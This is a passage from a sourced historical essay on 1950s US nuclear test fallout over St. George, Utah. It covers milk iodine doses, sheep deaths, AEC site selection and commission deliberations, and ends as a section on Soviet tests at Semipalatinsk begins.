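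Estimates of the dose in St. George are close to these numbers. Dunning estimates 2.5 rads over a lifetime, and he puts the highest dose from Harry anywhere at about 5 rads, for two people at a ranch. Collison's staff used readings from an aircraft survey the day after the test to calculate lifetime doses of 4 R in St. George, 3.5 R in Fredonia, Arizona, and 3 R in several other towns. These figures assume that a person always stays outdoors in one spot and that rain and wind remove no fallout, so most residents received less. At the usual rate of decay, about 3.1 R of the 4 R in St. George would come in the first year.

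St. George therefore probably stayed under the limit for gamma rays, but not by much. Harry was the ninth of eleven tests that spring, and the annual limit covered all eleven. Dunning told the press that the highest lifetime dose in any American town before that series had been about 0.5 R.

Staying under the limit also did not rule out harm. If all 4,500 residents had received 3.9 rem, the later risk estimate of 8 deaths per 10,000 people per rem would predict about 14 extra cancer deaths. AEC officials did not have that estimate in 1953, but they had chosen the dose they were prepared to let a whole town receive.

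Dunning announced a limit for radioactivity in the air of 1 microcurie per cubic meter, averaged over 24 hours. The average in St. George was 1.26, about five times the highest level the AEC had ever found in an inhabited place within 200 miles of the site. Collison nevertheless concluded that the town had not exceeded the limit, because most of the particles were too large to reach the lungs. Half the mass of the morning's dust was in particles wider than 42 micrometers, which supports his point about lungs. But large particles still settle on gardens and pasture, and people swallow many of those they breathe in.

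Good cites a magazine's later statement that residents had been exposed to 1,260 times the concentration permitted for radiation workers. That figure apparently comes from the same measurement, compared with a limit of 0.001 microcurie instead of 1. The same air sample could therefore be judged safe or far over the limit, depending on the standard used.

Some people reported falling ill at once. Butrico visited the Orderville mine, where four people had complained of vomiting, headaches or other symptoms. He estimated that radiation there had peaked at 0.04 to 0.06 R an hour, and told them that a stomach upset or anxiety was a more likely cause. Good describes burns, hair loss and fever among people caught outdoors in the cloud. A whole-body dose of 5 rem is far too small to cause vomiting or hair loss. Either these people had other illnesses, or they were exposed to much heavier fallout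 than the monitors measured, perhaps from particles on their skin.

### The milk nobody measured

The 3.9 R limit covered only gamma rays from outside the body, not iodine-131 in milk, which gave children near Semipalatinsk most of their thyroid dose.

The safety staff tried to sample local milk. On May 21, two days after the test, Dunning and a staff officer ordered samples from the farms that supplied St. George and asked Los Alamos how to test them. Butrico tried to get a list of producers but couldn't find either of the two people who could help him. He told a colleague that this was just as well, since people might be disturbed to learn that officials were collecting milk, and "it would not take much to start wild rumors". He bought a quart at a store instead, and learned from the producer that the cows had been milked on the evening of the test. He also had a sample of goat's milk.

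Scientists who later tried to reconstruct the doses found no measurements of iodine-131 in Utah milk from 1953. Arthur Wolff of the Public Health Service wrote in 1962, in a passage Good quotes, that "no one was looking at the internal exposure picture then". He compared the probable levels in milk near Cedar City in May 1953 with those after the 1957 fire at Windscale, a British reactor.

In *Observed Relations Between the Deposition Level of Fresh Fission Products* (1963), Harold Knapp of the AEC's Fallout Studies Branch estimated how much iodine-131 from fallout got into milk. He had no milk measurements from 1953, so he used ones from Nevada tests in the summer of 1962, when monitors had recorded both gamma radiation over pastures and iodine-131 in local milk. For each milliroentgen an hour (a thousandth of an R) of gamma radiation in the open field 24 hours after a test, iodine-131 in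 milk reached about 25,000 to 100,000 picocuries per liter. A picocurie is about two radioactive decays a minute. The level peaked four days after the fallout, then halved every four to five and a half days.

Knapp converted milk levels into thyroid doses with this formula:

dose in rads = 0.000171 × *L* × *T* × *f* × *I* / *M*

*L* is the number of liters a child drinks each day, *T* is the number of days the iodine in the milk takes to halve, *f* is the share of swallowed iodine that reaches the thyroid, and *M* is the thyroid's weight in grams. *I* is a notional starting level in the milk, about a third higher than the measured peak. Knapp assumed an infant with a two-gram thyroid who drank a liter a day and absorbed 30 percent of the iodine. If the milk peaked at 200,000 picocuries per liter and *T* was five days, the infant received 34 rads.

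Thirty-six hours after the Harry test, monitors measured 16 milliroentgens an hour in the pastures that supplied St. George. Knapp calculated that the reading at 24 hours would have been 27 milliroentgens an hour, which implied a peak of 675,000 to 2.7 million picocuries per liter of milk. He estimated the resulting dose to an infant's thyroid at 76 to 380 rads.

That range does not quite match his own numbers. Elsewhere in the report he gives 3.6 to 18 rads for each milliroentgen an hour, so a reading of 27 would mean 97 to 486 rads. His printed range fits a reading of about 21, so he may have made a mistake or kept a result from an earlier draft. Other scientists later quoted Knapp's estimate, from the same method, as 120 to 440 rads, presumably because he had revised it. The Committee for Nuclear Information, a citizens' group in St. Louis, independently estimated 100 to 700 rads, while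 another scientist got 68 by a method he considered less reliable.

The assumptions behind all of these ranges matter more than the differences among them. Knapp applied ratios from 1962 to a different bomb and a different season, and warned that the type of pasture, the cows' other feed and the weather could all change the result. His figures also describe a heavy drinker of milk from local pasture, not the average child. But he expected his method to work best for particles of roughly 20 to 50 micrometers, and most of the dust that Collison's samplers caught in St. George was about that size. A dose of around 100 rads or more is therefore credible for some infants in St. George, where the official whole-body estimate was 2.5 rads.

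Officials could have prevented much of this cheaply. According to Knapp's curve, a family that switched to powdered milk three days after the fallout would have avoided about three-quarters of the dose. In 1963 he recommended that monitors alert the owners of cows wherever the 24-hour reading exceeded 0.2 milliroentgens an hour. The reading at St. George had been about 135 times that. Utah's health authorities acted in 1962 to reduce iodine in Salt Lake City's milk. Yet Dunning's account of St. George, written five years after Knapp's report, gives the whole-body dose and does not mention thyroids.

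Ignorance explains part of this. In 1953 the test site had no procedure of its own for testing milk, and scientists had not yet properly recognized the danger of iodine-131 in fallout. But by the third day after Harry, the staff were suspicious enough of the milk to want samples, and they gave up on a proper survey because it might alarm people.

### The sheep

Ranchers were the first to see damage. Their sheep had wintered on open range north and east of the test site and were on their way to Utah for lambing. In the spring and summer of 1953, ewes developed sores and lost their wool, and many lambs were stillborn or deformed. The rancher Kern Bulloch remembered lambs "born with little legs, kind of pot-bellied".

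Knapp counted the losses in a 1979 study, which the Cibola Citizen's *Requiem for RECA* summarizes. Of 11,710 sheep grazing between 40 miles north and 160 miles east of the site, 1,420 pregnant ewes died, along with 2,970 newborn lambs. Harry and an earlier test, Nancy, had put the most fallout on their range.

The AEC sent veterinarians to take samples and had its laboratories at Los Alamos and Hanford irradiate sheep for comparison. One of the veterinarians wrote that radiation was "at least a contributing factor" in the deaths. But in a report published in January 1954, the AEC said that radioactivity had nothing to do with the deaths. Officials told ranchers that malnutrition or some combination of other causes was responsible. According to Good, when the rancher Doug Clark asked how radiation affected a sheep's internal organs, an official called him a "dumb sheepman" and told him he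 was too stupid to understand the answer.

Clark had asked the right question. The AEC argued that the gamma and beta doses were too low to do harm, but sheep grazing on contaminated range also swallow fallout. Knapp's milk study shows how misleading external measurements can be. He calculated that iodine could give a child's thyroid 50 to 250 times the dose it received from gamma rays. In 1979 he told a House subcommittee that fallout was the primary cause of the sheep deaths. His sheep study came 26 years after the deaths and could not rule out poor feed as a contributing cause, but it considered the fallout the animals had swallowed, which the official explanation had left out.

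The Bulloch family and other ranchers, who by their count had lost 1,500 sheep, sued the government in 1955, claiming that it had conducted the tests negligently. At the trial in 1956, government witnesses blamed malnutrition and the weather. Judge A. Sherman Christensen awarded the ranchers nothing. He acknowledged that three veterinarians had dissented, but he found that radiation had neither caused nor substantially contributed to the losses, and that the highest possible doses were "well within the permissible maximums".

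In 1980 the House subcommittee concluded that the government had suppressed and disregarded evidence, both in its investigation and in court. Christensen reopened the case and in 1982 set aside his own judgment, finding that the government had deceived him. A federal appeals court reversed him the next year, holding that the new evidence did not amount to fraud on the court. The full appeals court agreed in 1985, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 1986, so the original judgment stood.

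The appeals courts ruled on whether the ranchers had met the very high standard for overturning an old judgment, so their rulings do not show that the sheep died of malnutrition. The AEC's denial also hurt the residents of St. George. The dead animals were a warning that fallout could do harm through food, and an open investigation in 1953 might have led officials to examine milk ten years before Knapp did.

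### What the AEC told people

In January 1951 the AEC put up handbills, printed in red, around the new test site. They announced that the agency would use part of the Las Vegas bombing range for "test work necessary to the atomic weapons development program", according to the text in the Mojave Project's *Downwind Upshot-Knothole*. Good reports that the AEC did not tell nearby residents about the first explosion beforehand, and that its early statements promised "adequate assurances of safety". But the AEC agreed to tell Kodak about coming tests because fallout had spoiled photographic film in 1951, according to a book the Cibola Citizen cites.

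After Harry, the AEC announced that the fallout measured in St. George and on the roads was not hazardous. *Atomic Winds*, an editorial in Cedar City's Iron County Record, pointed out that officials had nevertheless told families to stay indoors and checked motorists at five places. It asked whether the radiation would "come and go" or accumulate in people's bodies, and said nobody could yet give a complete answer.

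The newspaper then reprinted much of Dunning's briefing from the beginning of the series. He had correctly explained that fallout was a matter of degree, that everyone receives natural radiation, and that a Geiger counter can go off its scale at harmless levels. He had also compared fallout with medical examinations, listing up to 0.3 R for a chest X-ray and 20 to 30 R for a fluoroscopy. These comparisons were less fair, because an X-ray machine irradiates part of a patient who expects some benefit, while fallout irradiates the whole body and can get inside it. As evidence of safety, he noted that about 25 R was needed to produce a detectable change in the blood, but he did not mention cancer. The briefing concluded that fallout outside the test area had been "in no way harmful to humans, animals or crops". Readers in southern Utah saw that sentence just after Harry, when the briefing's figures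 for the highest doses were already out of date.

In part of a film it made with residents of St. George, the AEC also told viewers that fallout was nothing to worry about. In 1957 it issued a booklet to advise farmers on protecting livestock and food. Butrico, the AEC's own monitor, had wanted something more practical much earlier. At the end of his report on Harry, he wrote that most people within 200 miles of the site did not know what precautions the AEC was taking. He proposed sending teams to speak to local groups, or printing pocket cards like those used for civil defense.

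Residents could have used such cards without understanding any physics. The instructions could have been to come indoors when alerted by radio, wash off dust and avoid giving children fresh local milk for a few weeks. But residents would also have learned from these instructions that fallout could hurt them, which the AEC denied in its press releases.

### Reconstructing the fallout on a computer

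Monitors in the 1950s could measure fallout only where they had instruments, so later researchers have had to estimate what fell elsewhere. Philippe and colleagues did this for the whole country by combining records of each test with modern weather reconstructions, which gave hourly winds on a grid with points about 31 kilometers apart. They started each simulation with the cloud ten minutes after the explosion. For a bomb exploded on a tower, they put 77.5 percent of the radioactivity in the cap of the mushroom, 15 percent just below it and 7.5 percent in the stem. A computer model then tracked nine million particles for ten days as winds carried them and gravity and rain brought them down.

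Philippe and colleagues checked the results against the National Cancer Institute's estimates of the iodine-131 that 51 Nevada tests deposited in each county.

| Comparison with the institute's estimates | 31 tower shots | 20 air bursts, after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Results within a factor of 2 | 59% | 64% |
| Results within a factor of 10 | 97% | 99% |
| Average error | About 1.5 times too low | Almost none |

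The tower shots are a better test of the method than the air bursts. For air bursts, the researchers chose the particle sizes that best matched the institute's estimates, so close agreement was partly built in. The institute's figures are also indirect estimates of iodine, drawn mainly from sheets of sticky film at 40 to 95 stations that caught radioactive dust of every kind. Agreement within a factor of about two for most counties is good enough to map where fallout went, but it is little help in estimating how much iodine a particular child drank in 1953.

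Using the same method, Philippe and colleagues found that Trinity's fallout spread across the central United States within 48 hours and reached 46 states within ten days. Weather observations from July 1945 were sparse, so they repeated the simulation with ten slightly different versions of the weather. Fallout reached 46 states in six of them and 45 in the other four. But the count includes every state where any fallout landed, and the map shows total radioactivity rather than dose, so most of those states may have received very little.

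The amounts were much larger close to Trinity. The heaviest fallout landed about 20 miles northeast of the tower, where monitors recorded levels high enough to make people seriously ill, though they checked only a few places. About 65,000 people lived in the counties at greatest risk. The Army, which was keeping the bomb secret, had not warned them.

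## Why did the United States test in Nevada and go on after 1953?

The AEC chose Nevada in December 1950 because it wanted a site close to Los Alamos that could be ready within weeks. Its advisers expected some fallout to reach people outside the site, but thought careful attention to the weather would keep the doses acceptable. After fallout from the Harry test came down on St. George in May 1953, the commissioners questioned the test staff, adopted written rules and went on testing. By February 1955 the AEC's chairman would have preferred to test the largest bombs in the Pacific, but the tests stayed in Nevada.

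### From the Pacific to the mainland

In January 1947, eighteen months after Trinity, the Los Alamos physicist Reines examined whether the United States could safely test bombs on its own mainland. In *Spread of Radioactive Contamination from a Tower-Burst Atomic Bomb*, Reines (1947) estimated from rough measurements that the dose 120 miles from Trinity had been 5 to 10 R over two weeks, and called the results "a cause for alarm". He suggested paving the ground under the tower and vacuuming the area around it so that the explosion would pick up less dirt. He thought the Trinity site was as suitable as any, but that a reliable answer about safety would need more research.

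President Truman opposed tests at home, according to *Origins of the Nevada Test Site*, an official history (Fehner and Gosling, 2000). The government tested in the Pacific instead. The 1948 tests at Enewetak, an atoll in the Marshall Islands, succeeded, but they required a naval task force with destroyers and constant air cover. Admiral William Parsons then proposed looking for a mainland site. He saw practical benefits, and also a chance to teach the public that the bomb was not so horrible that it had to be tested 5,000 miles away.

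Captain Howard Hutchinson, a Navy meteorologist, studied the idea and concluded that tests in the Southwest would do "no harm to population, economy or industry" if the military prepared the site properly and waited for the right weather. During two-thirds of the year, he thought, conditions would be perfectly safe 40 percent of the time. He warned that the prevailing winds would carry some radioactivity east over inhabited land. If the government could not accept even that, he suggested testing on the Carolina coast, where the wind would carry the fallout out to sea. But people lived on nearly all the usable land there, and in March 1949 the AEC decided that a mainland site was "not desirable" except in a national emergency.

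The Soviet Union exploded its first bomb that August, and the Korean War began the following June. The war threatened to take the ships and aircraft that the AEC needed for Greenhouse, a test series planned for Enewetak in the spring of 1951. Greenhouse would test some of the principles of a thermonuclear weapon. Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, found it "almost fantastic" that the laboratory might lose the Pacific just when it most needed to make progress. In July 1950 Dean asked the Defense Department to help find a mainland site for use in an emergency. Within a week they had a short list of five sites.

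| Candidate | People downwind within 125 miles | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Las Vegas bombing range, Nevada | 4,100 | Farther from Los Alamos than White Sands |
| White Sands, New Mexico | More than 15,000 | Winds might turn toward El Paso |
| Dugway, Utah | More than 350,000 | Near Salt Lake City |
| North Carolina coast | No figure | Not government land; far from Los Alamos |
| Texas Gulf coast | No figure | Not government land; wind blows onshore |

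The figure of 4,100 was based on the bombs exploding in the northwest part of the Las Vegas range. Holmes and Narver, the AEC's contractor, soon recommended two valleys in the southeast, which were closer to an airfield, cheaper to build on and hidden from public roads. The new location was only 65 miles from Las Vegas and was also closer to St. George. A later AEC comparison still found fewer people downwind of the Las Vegas range than of the other two military ranges.

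### "A little more radiation"

On August 1, 1950, a group that included the physicists Enrico Fermi and Edward Teller met at Los Alamos to discuss the radiation hazard. *Discussion of radiological hazards associated with a continental test site*, the laboratory's report on the meeting, considered a 25-kiloton bomb on a tower. It concluded that nobody outside a half-circle with a 100-mile radius would receive more than an emergency limit of 6 to 12 R. Doses could be higher inside the half-circle, which lay north and east of a line from Las Vegas to Tonopah.

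The group required meteorologists to choose the day and to predict with 99.9 percent accuracy that no rain would fall nearby for ten hours. Fermi suggested telling people who might receive doses near the upper limit to stay indoors and take showers. The group did not expect anyone to be killed or even hurt, but thought people might receive "perhaps a little more radiation than medical authorities say is absolutely safe".

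The upper limit was three times the 3.9 R a year that the AEC later allowed civilians. If everyone in a town of 4,500 received 6 to 12 rem, the later risk estimate would predict 22 to 43 extra cancer deaths. Even without that estimate, the scientists knew they were discussing doses above the accepted safe level. The condition about rain was also unrealistic, because an unpredicted thunderstorm was always possible, as the AEC's experts told the commissioners in 1953.

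Six weeks after the meeting, the Joint Chiefs of Staff decided they could spare the ships for Greenhouse, ending the emergency that had prompted the search. The AEC still wanted a site at home because it expected to test regularly and did not want to depend on the military for transport. On October 25, with Chinese forces about to intervene in Korea, Dean persuaded Truman of the need for one.

The Atomic Energy Commission's *Report by the Director of Military Application*, the staff paper that recommended Las Vegas that December, called a supplementary test site the "over-riding requirement" for rapid progress in weapons development. The staff wanted small tests to become "a routine laboratory activity" and thought that being near Los Alamos "could outweigh partial deficiencies in other respects". Alaska's remoteness was an advantage, but a site there would take too long to develop. The staff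 rejected the Carolina coast partly because daily records showed that good weather there was rarer than the averages suggested, so testers might face long delays.

In this paper, the staff called safety the most critical problem in choosing a site. They promised that testers would wait for the safest weather instead of keeping to a rigid schedule as they had at Trinity. Experts judged that the AEC could "certainly" explode 25 kilotons within acceptable limits and "probably" 50. But the paper also promised speed, and did not explain whether testers would delay or accept less safe conditions if the weather stayed bad. It also recommended "judicious handling" of public information so that people would accept the AEC's safety factors.

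Truman approved the Nevada site on December 18, 1950, and the first bomb exploded there forty days later. Los Alamos had found possible flaws in the designs for the Greenhouse series and wanted to test them before that series began. Colonel George Schlatter, who headed the AEC's test activities branch, called this early testing the "Hurry-Up Operation".

### Ten days in May 1953

After more than two years of testing in Nevada, the AEC still had no written rules for deciding when to fire a bomb. On May 13, 1953, the commissioners discussed a related question, which bombs to test in the Pacific instead (Atomic Energy Commission, *Meeting No. 862*, 1953). The Simon test in April had been far more powerful than expected, and a rainstorm the next day had carried some of its fallout to the ground near Troy, New York. John Bugher, who had succeeded Warren as head of the Division of Biology and Medicine,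 estimated the highest potential dose there at 2 R. Dean remarked that everyone had understood that relatively large bombs would go to the Pacific, but that the AEC had no firm criteria for deciding which ones.

Five days later, at the Atomic Energy Commission's *Meeting No. 863* (1953), the commissioners approved an extra test at the end of the series, using a bomb much more powerful than any the AEC had exploded in Nevada. Dean worried that it could shake nearby towns badly or drop severe fallout on distant ones. Alvin Graves, the Los Alamos physicist in charge of the tests, replied that because this would be the last test, the staff could choose the weather with great care. An aircraft would drop the bomb so that it exploded at least 1,000 feet up, which would leave less fallout nearby. Dean asked whether the AEC needed to announce the unusual yield, and Graves and Brigadier General Kenneth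 Fields thought it did not. Graves said people nearby would probably not notice the greater power.

Harry exploded the next morning. On May 20, at the Atomic Energy Commission's *Meeting No. 864* (1953), the commissioners asked for a statement of the criteria for firing a test shot. Commissioner Eugene Zuckert had already asked for one in a memo.

Graves answered in person on May 21, at the Atomic Energy Commission's *Meeting No. 865* (1953). His staff would not fire if winds between 30,000 and 45,000 feet were blowing toward St. George, if wind conditions would focus the blast on Las Vegas, or if forecasters expected rain near the site or along the path of the cloud. They reviewed the forecasts until half an hour before each test. Graves said the rules were unwritten but that the staff had followed them rigidly.

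The rules depended on a forecast, so they had failed to protect St. George two days earlier when the wind shifted. Graves also did not mention any limit on how powerful a bomb the staff could explode on a low tower.

Marion Boyer, the AEC's general manager, asked whether the staff were more likely to take chances when they fell behind schedule. Graves, who was defending his own work, said they took none, but admitted that mistakes in judgment were always possible, especially at the end of "a very tiring test series". Three days earlier he had offered to take special care over the weather because no other test would follow, which implies that the staff were less free to wait when other tests were due.

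Commissioners Zuckert and Henry Smyth, a physicist, said that populated areas had escaped serious fallout partly by luck, and Graves and Bugher agreed that the AEC had been somewhat lucky. Zuckert asked what would happen if rain brought fallout down on a town. Bugher replied that a heavy storm within three hours of a test could produce many R per hour. The AEC could evacuate a small area in time, but people in a city like Salt Lake City could only stay indoors. Dean asked the staff to do everything possible to avoid more fallout on St. George.

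Zuckert returned to the extra test on May 22, at the Atomic Energy Commission's *Meeting No. 866* (1953). He wanted the AEC to study an alternative to Nevada, and discussed with Smyth and Fields how much money and time it would take to move the big bomb to Enewetak. He argued mainly that, given the public mood, a single unforeseeable incident could end testing in the United States. Smyth saw no great danger from the yield, since the bomb would explode high up and the staff could wait for exactly the right weather, but he too worried about public relations. Zuckert also pointed out that the AEC had not said how powerful the bomb was in its letter asking President Eisenhower to approve the nuclear material for the test.

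Eisenhower had approved the test by May 27, according to the Atomic Energy Commission's *Meeting No. 871* (1953). The released minutes do not show whether anyone had told him the yield. The test ended the series on June 4. It went ahead after extra care over the weather but was not moved to the Pacific.

ACHRE reports that the AEC had set a limit of 50 kilotons for Nevada and exceeded it by 10 kilotons in 1953. The extra test must have been the one that exceeded it. The limit was probably looser than this suggests, because the 1950 staff paper had expected to raise it and Dean had just said that no firm criteria existed. Total yield was also a poor guide to danger, since Harry, on its 300-foot tower, had been well under the limit at 32 kilotons.

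### The rules of 1954

A committee that studied the Nevada site reported on February 1, 1954. The Atomic Energy Commission let preparations for the next tests continue, but asked two groups of outside advisers for their views before approving the site's continued use. Its *Use of the Nevada Proving Grounds* (1954) sets out the revised rules, which linked a bomb's yield to the height at which it was detonated.

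| Type of explosion | Maximum yield |
|---|---|
| On or below the surface | 1 kiloton |
| On a 300-foot tower | 25 kilotons |
| On a 500-foot tower | 50 kilotons, after a smaller test at that height |
| Dropped from an aircraft, with the fireball clear of the ground | 80 kilotons |

Harry's actual yield would have exceeded the limit for its tower. The rule might not have stopped the test, because the designers had expected a smaller explosion, but it required planners to allow for error.

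The staff also had to justify each test separately and plan how to control the fallout from dangerous ones. They could fire a risky shot only when forecasters expected the weather to stay good, and everyone had to accept delays. Less risky tests could go ahead in the meantime, so the staff could keep working without firing a risky shot on a bad forecast. This was a practical answer to Boyer's question about schedule pressure.

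The Advisory Committee on Biology and Medicine strongly supported the site. It wrote that speed was essential to national survival, so the country had to accept "some risks, immediate and long term". It wanted officials to acknowledge these risks "frankly and publicly", and recommended a maximum of ten tests a year, normally with no more than three high-yield tower shots. The General Advisory Committee, a group of scientists chaired by physicist Isidor Rabi, opposed any fixed limit. It said it knew of no substitute for Nevada that would let the United States keep its lead, but conceded that some danger would always remain. The staff sided with Rabi's committee and left out the cap.

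The biology committee's argument could have come from someone who had counted the harm in full and still chose to go ahead. But the committee did not estimate the harm, and the AEC film that told viewers fallout was nothing to worry about did not follow its advice about candor. The committee also urged the AEC to study more of the radioactive elements in fallout, including iodine, and to study broadly how they moved through food chains. This advice came less than a year after Harry and nine years before Knapp's report on milk.

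### February 23, 1955

The next series began in February 1955 under the new rules, and bad weather soon delayed it. On the afternoon of February 23, the commissioners received a letter from Senator Clinton Anderson, who headed the congressional committee that oversaw the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). The AEC's *Meeting No. 1062* (1955) includes a transcript of what the commissioners said about the letter.

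Anderson wrote that he had always supported the Nevada site, but that the test series had already lost a week. A weather scientist had told his committee that about one day in 25 met all the safety criteria. Hutchinson's estimate for the Southwest, made for smaller bombs and different rules, had been ten times as high. Anderson asked whether the AEC should test only very small bombs in Nevada and take the rest to the Pacific, where it could schedule them precisely. He did not want to take any real risk with public health, but he argued that if the precautions were necessary, the site might no longer save time.

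Lewis Strauss, who had succeeded Dean as chairman, said he had been "cool" toward Nevada since the spring of 1953 but had gone along with the majority. If the decision were his alone, he would ship the two large bombs to Enewetak and explode them on a raft. That might take 60 or 90 days, he said, but at the present rate the Nevada tests might take just as long.

Thomas Murray, another commissioner, did not believe the move would be that quick. He feared the AEC would give up Nevada, spend another year looking for a new site and do no testing in the meantime. "We must not let anything interfere with this series of tests -- nothing," he said. But he suggested telling Anderson that the AEC was taking more precautions than before and would look for another site, perhaps in Alaska.

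Willard Libby, a chemist on the commission, thought that moving the tests to the Pacific would seriously set back the weapons program. When Strauss mentioned that Las Vegas newspapers had ridiculed a state legislator's bill asking the AEC to leave Nevada, Libby called their view sensible. He said that people had to learn to live with the facts of life, "and part of the facts ...". Strauss replied that this was all right if you didn't live next door to it. Kenneth Nichols, the general manager, added, "Or live under it." Libby later said that he did not want radioactivity "falling on people's necks", but that moving was still a very serious matter.

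Strauss then described the latest fallout charts, which showed two good directions for the cloud. One ran north over a mining settlement, where the men would stay in the mines while buses took the women and children away. The other ran almost due south through a corridor so narrow that a ten-degree shift in the wind would cause trouble. Pioche and St. George, "which they apparently always plaster", lay to the east. He added that the staff had "never paid much attention to that before".

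Graves had told the commissioners in 1953 that he would not fire when high winds were blowing toward St. George. Chairman Strauss's remark shows that he believed the town was hit repeatedly, and nobody at the meeting contradicted him on this. But he was speaking loosely and secondhand, so the remark does not prove that the staff had ignored Graves's rule. Nichols objected only that the commissioners had seen the same charts when they reviewed the safety criteria. Strauss answered that those charts had not shown "hot spots", places where local weather brings down extra fallout.

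The commissioners therefore had a specific precaution in front of them. The main considerations for the two large bombs were these.

| | Fire in Nevada | Ship to Enewetak |
|---|---|---|
| Time | About 50 days, if suitable days come once in 25 | 60 to 90 days by Strauss's guess; longer by Murray's |
| Other costs they mentioned | Public anger that could stop future tests | A setback to the weapons program; troops could not easily attend |
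| Harm to people near Nevada | No estimate | None from these two bombs |

The figure of 50 days assumes that suitable days come at random, so that each bomb waits 25 days on average. In that case, the ship would have added only 10 to 40 days. But Nichols thought the recent weather had been unusual, and if one day in ten was suitable, the ship would have added 40 to 70 days. The Pacific was also inhabited, and the United States had already moved the people of Enewetak and Bikini off their islands to make room for testing.

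No one in the transcript asked how many people might be exposed, what dose they might receive or how many might become ill. If another test had given St. George the 2.5 to 4 rem that the safety staff estimated for Harry, the later risk estimate would predict 9 to 14 cancer deaths. Assuming, for illustration, a one-in-ten chance of such a dose, the expected toll would be about one death, not counting damage to children's thyroids. Men who believed that national survival depended on speed might have accepted that risk for a month's progress, even if they gave full weight to the residents' welfare. The transcript is therefore stronger evidence that the commissioners did not count the harm than that counting it would have changed their decision.

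They could have answered that they had already considered safety when they set the criteria, as Nichols reminded them. But a dose limit treats every exposure below it as harmless, so it gives no reason to wait once the forecast dose is below the limit. Thomas Shipman of Los Alamos rejected that assumption in 1956, when he wrote to Dunning that "the only good exposure is zero".

Strauss said he had "always been frightened" that something would happen to set the AEC back with the public for a long time. Zuckert had feared the same in 1953. This fear gave officials a reason to be cautious, since an accident that sickened a town could have ended testing in Nevada. But it gave them much less reason to prevent cancers that nobody could trace to a particular bomb.

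Strauss mentioned that Graves and Herbert York, head of the new weapons laboratory at Livermore, had discussed moving all future tests except small ones to the Pacific. They had not made a decision. After the discussion, Nichols took Anderson's letter so that his staff could draft a reply. In 1957 the AEC exploded the 44-kiloton Smoky in Nevada.

The series continued. At the Atomic Energy Commission's *Meeting No. 1065* on March 14, 1955, the commissioners agreed to distribute a health and safety fact sheet near the test site. Strauss asked for a list of fallout rumors so that the agency could rebut them, and Libby urged the agency to describe the problem realistically.

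## What did the Soviet Union do to its own people at Semipalatinsk and Totskoye?

The Soviet government told people near its Semipalatinsk test site almost nothing, while the AEC was handing out fact sheets near its own site. Four explosions at Semipalatinsk between 1949 and 1956 gave the surrounding villages most of their radiation, and officials evacuated people before only one of them. The outdoor dose in the village of Dolon was probably more than ten times what the AEC's staff calculated for St. George. In 1954 the Soviet army also held a mock battle under a real nuclear explosion at Totskoye, in southern Russia.

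### An "uninhabited" steppe

On August 21, 1947, the Communist Party's Central Committee and the Soviet government decided to build a test site on the Kazakh steppe. They called it the Mountain Seismic Station, according to Kudryavtsev (2010), and renamed it a training range the next year. Troops began moving there in June 1948, and the site was ready in July 1949. Prisoners did the early construction under Lavrenti Beria, the secret police chief who ran the bomb project.

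Soviet planners wanted flat ground for the Semipalatinsk site, a railroad and a river within reach, and enough isolation to keep spies away. The site was also close to the nuclear industry in the southern Urals. In Qalam's *Kazakhstan Is Still Paying the Price for Nuclear Tests*, Togzhan Kassenova, a nuclear policy scholar who has read the archival documents, says distance from Moscow was also crucial, because fallout from an accident would not reach the Soviet heartland.

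The land around the site was thinly settled, with Kazakh herding villages mostly south of the Irtysh River and Russian farming villages north of it. The city of Semipalatinsk, with 120,000 people, was 75 miles (120 kilometers) from the site, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Many older Kazakhs had survived the famine that followed forced collectivization in the early 1930s. In *The Semipalatinsk Nuclear Test Site*, the Kazakh radiologist Balmukhanov (2014) argued that the government valued the region partly for its "uncomplaining population", though he cited no document showing that planners thought this way.

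History Today's *Kazakhstan's Nuclear Nightmare* reports that Beria declared the area "uninhabited". Bowdoin College's *Echoes of the Steppe* attributes the claim only to "Soviet officials", and Kassenova says the leadership considered the area sparsely populated. The quotation is therefore weak evidence of what Beria himself believed. By 1953 at the latest, the people running the tests knew the area was inhabited, because they sent trucks to evacuate some of its villages.

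### Four explosions close to the ground

The Soviet Union conducted more than 100 atmospheric tests at Semipalatinsk, but four of them gave people nearby over 95 percent of their collective dose, according to Bowdoin College, which cites a 2002 study by Gordeev and colleagues. All four bombs exploded on towers. Soviet scientists classified explosions by a scaled height:

scaled height = height in meters ÷ cube root of the yield in kilotons

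They counted anything below 35 as a surface explosion, which would produce heavy local fallout. The table's yields, heights and winds come from Drozdovitch and colleagues, who estimated average wind speed from how long the fallout took to arrive.

| Date | Yield | Height | Scaled height | Average wind | Places under the cloud |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 29, 1949 | 22 kt | 30 m | 11 | 47 km/h | Dolon, Mostik, Cheremushki, Kanonerka |
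| September 24, 1951 | 38 kt | 30 m | 9 | 26 km/h | Kainar, Abraly, Akbulak |
| August 12, 1953 | 400 kt | 30 m | 4 | 65 km/h | Sarzhal, Karaul |
| August 24, 1956 | 27 kt | 93 m | 31 | 71 km/h | Znamenka, Ust-Kamenogorsk |

By the same formula, the Harry test in Nevada had a scaled height of 29. A tower only 12 meters taller would have raised the 1956 bomb's scaled height above 35.

Estimates of the doses differ widely. In *External radiation dose reconstruction for settlements near the Semipalatinsk nuclear test site*, Stepanenko, Shinkarev and colleagues (2025) compared the available measurements for 18 settlements and calculated the first-year dose in open air. Their figures appear below with earlier estimates and the average thyroid doses that Drozdovitch and colleagues estimated for their mostly young study group.

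| Village | Main test | Outdoor dose, earlier estimates (rad) | Outdoor dose, 2025 estimate (rad) | Average thyroid dose, all tests (rad) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolon | 1949 | 60–195 | 50 (range 35–65) | 160 |
| Kanonerka | 1949 | 35–50 | 21 (13–31) | 110 |
| Kainar | 1951 | 11–87 | 21 (8–35) | 120 |
| Karaul | 1953 | 12–130 | 66 (38–94) | 15 |
| Sarzhal | 1953 | 21–209 | 85 (46–125) | 21 |
| Znamenka | 1956 | 8–12 | 7 (2–11) | No figure |

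The 2025 figure for Dolon is more believable than the older figure of 195 rad, which came from the center line of the fallout on an archival map. Dolon was near that line, but fallout thins quickly to either side. Stepanenko and colleagues based their estimate on radiation readings from the period and the cesium-137 still in the soil. They checked it against bricks and human teeth, which retain a trace of the radiation they have absorbed.

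### 1949 and 1951: no warning

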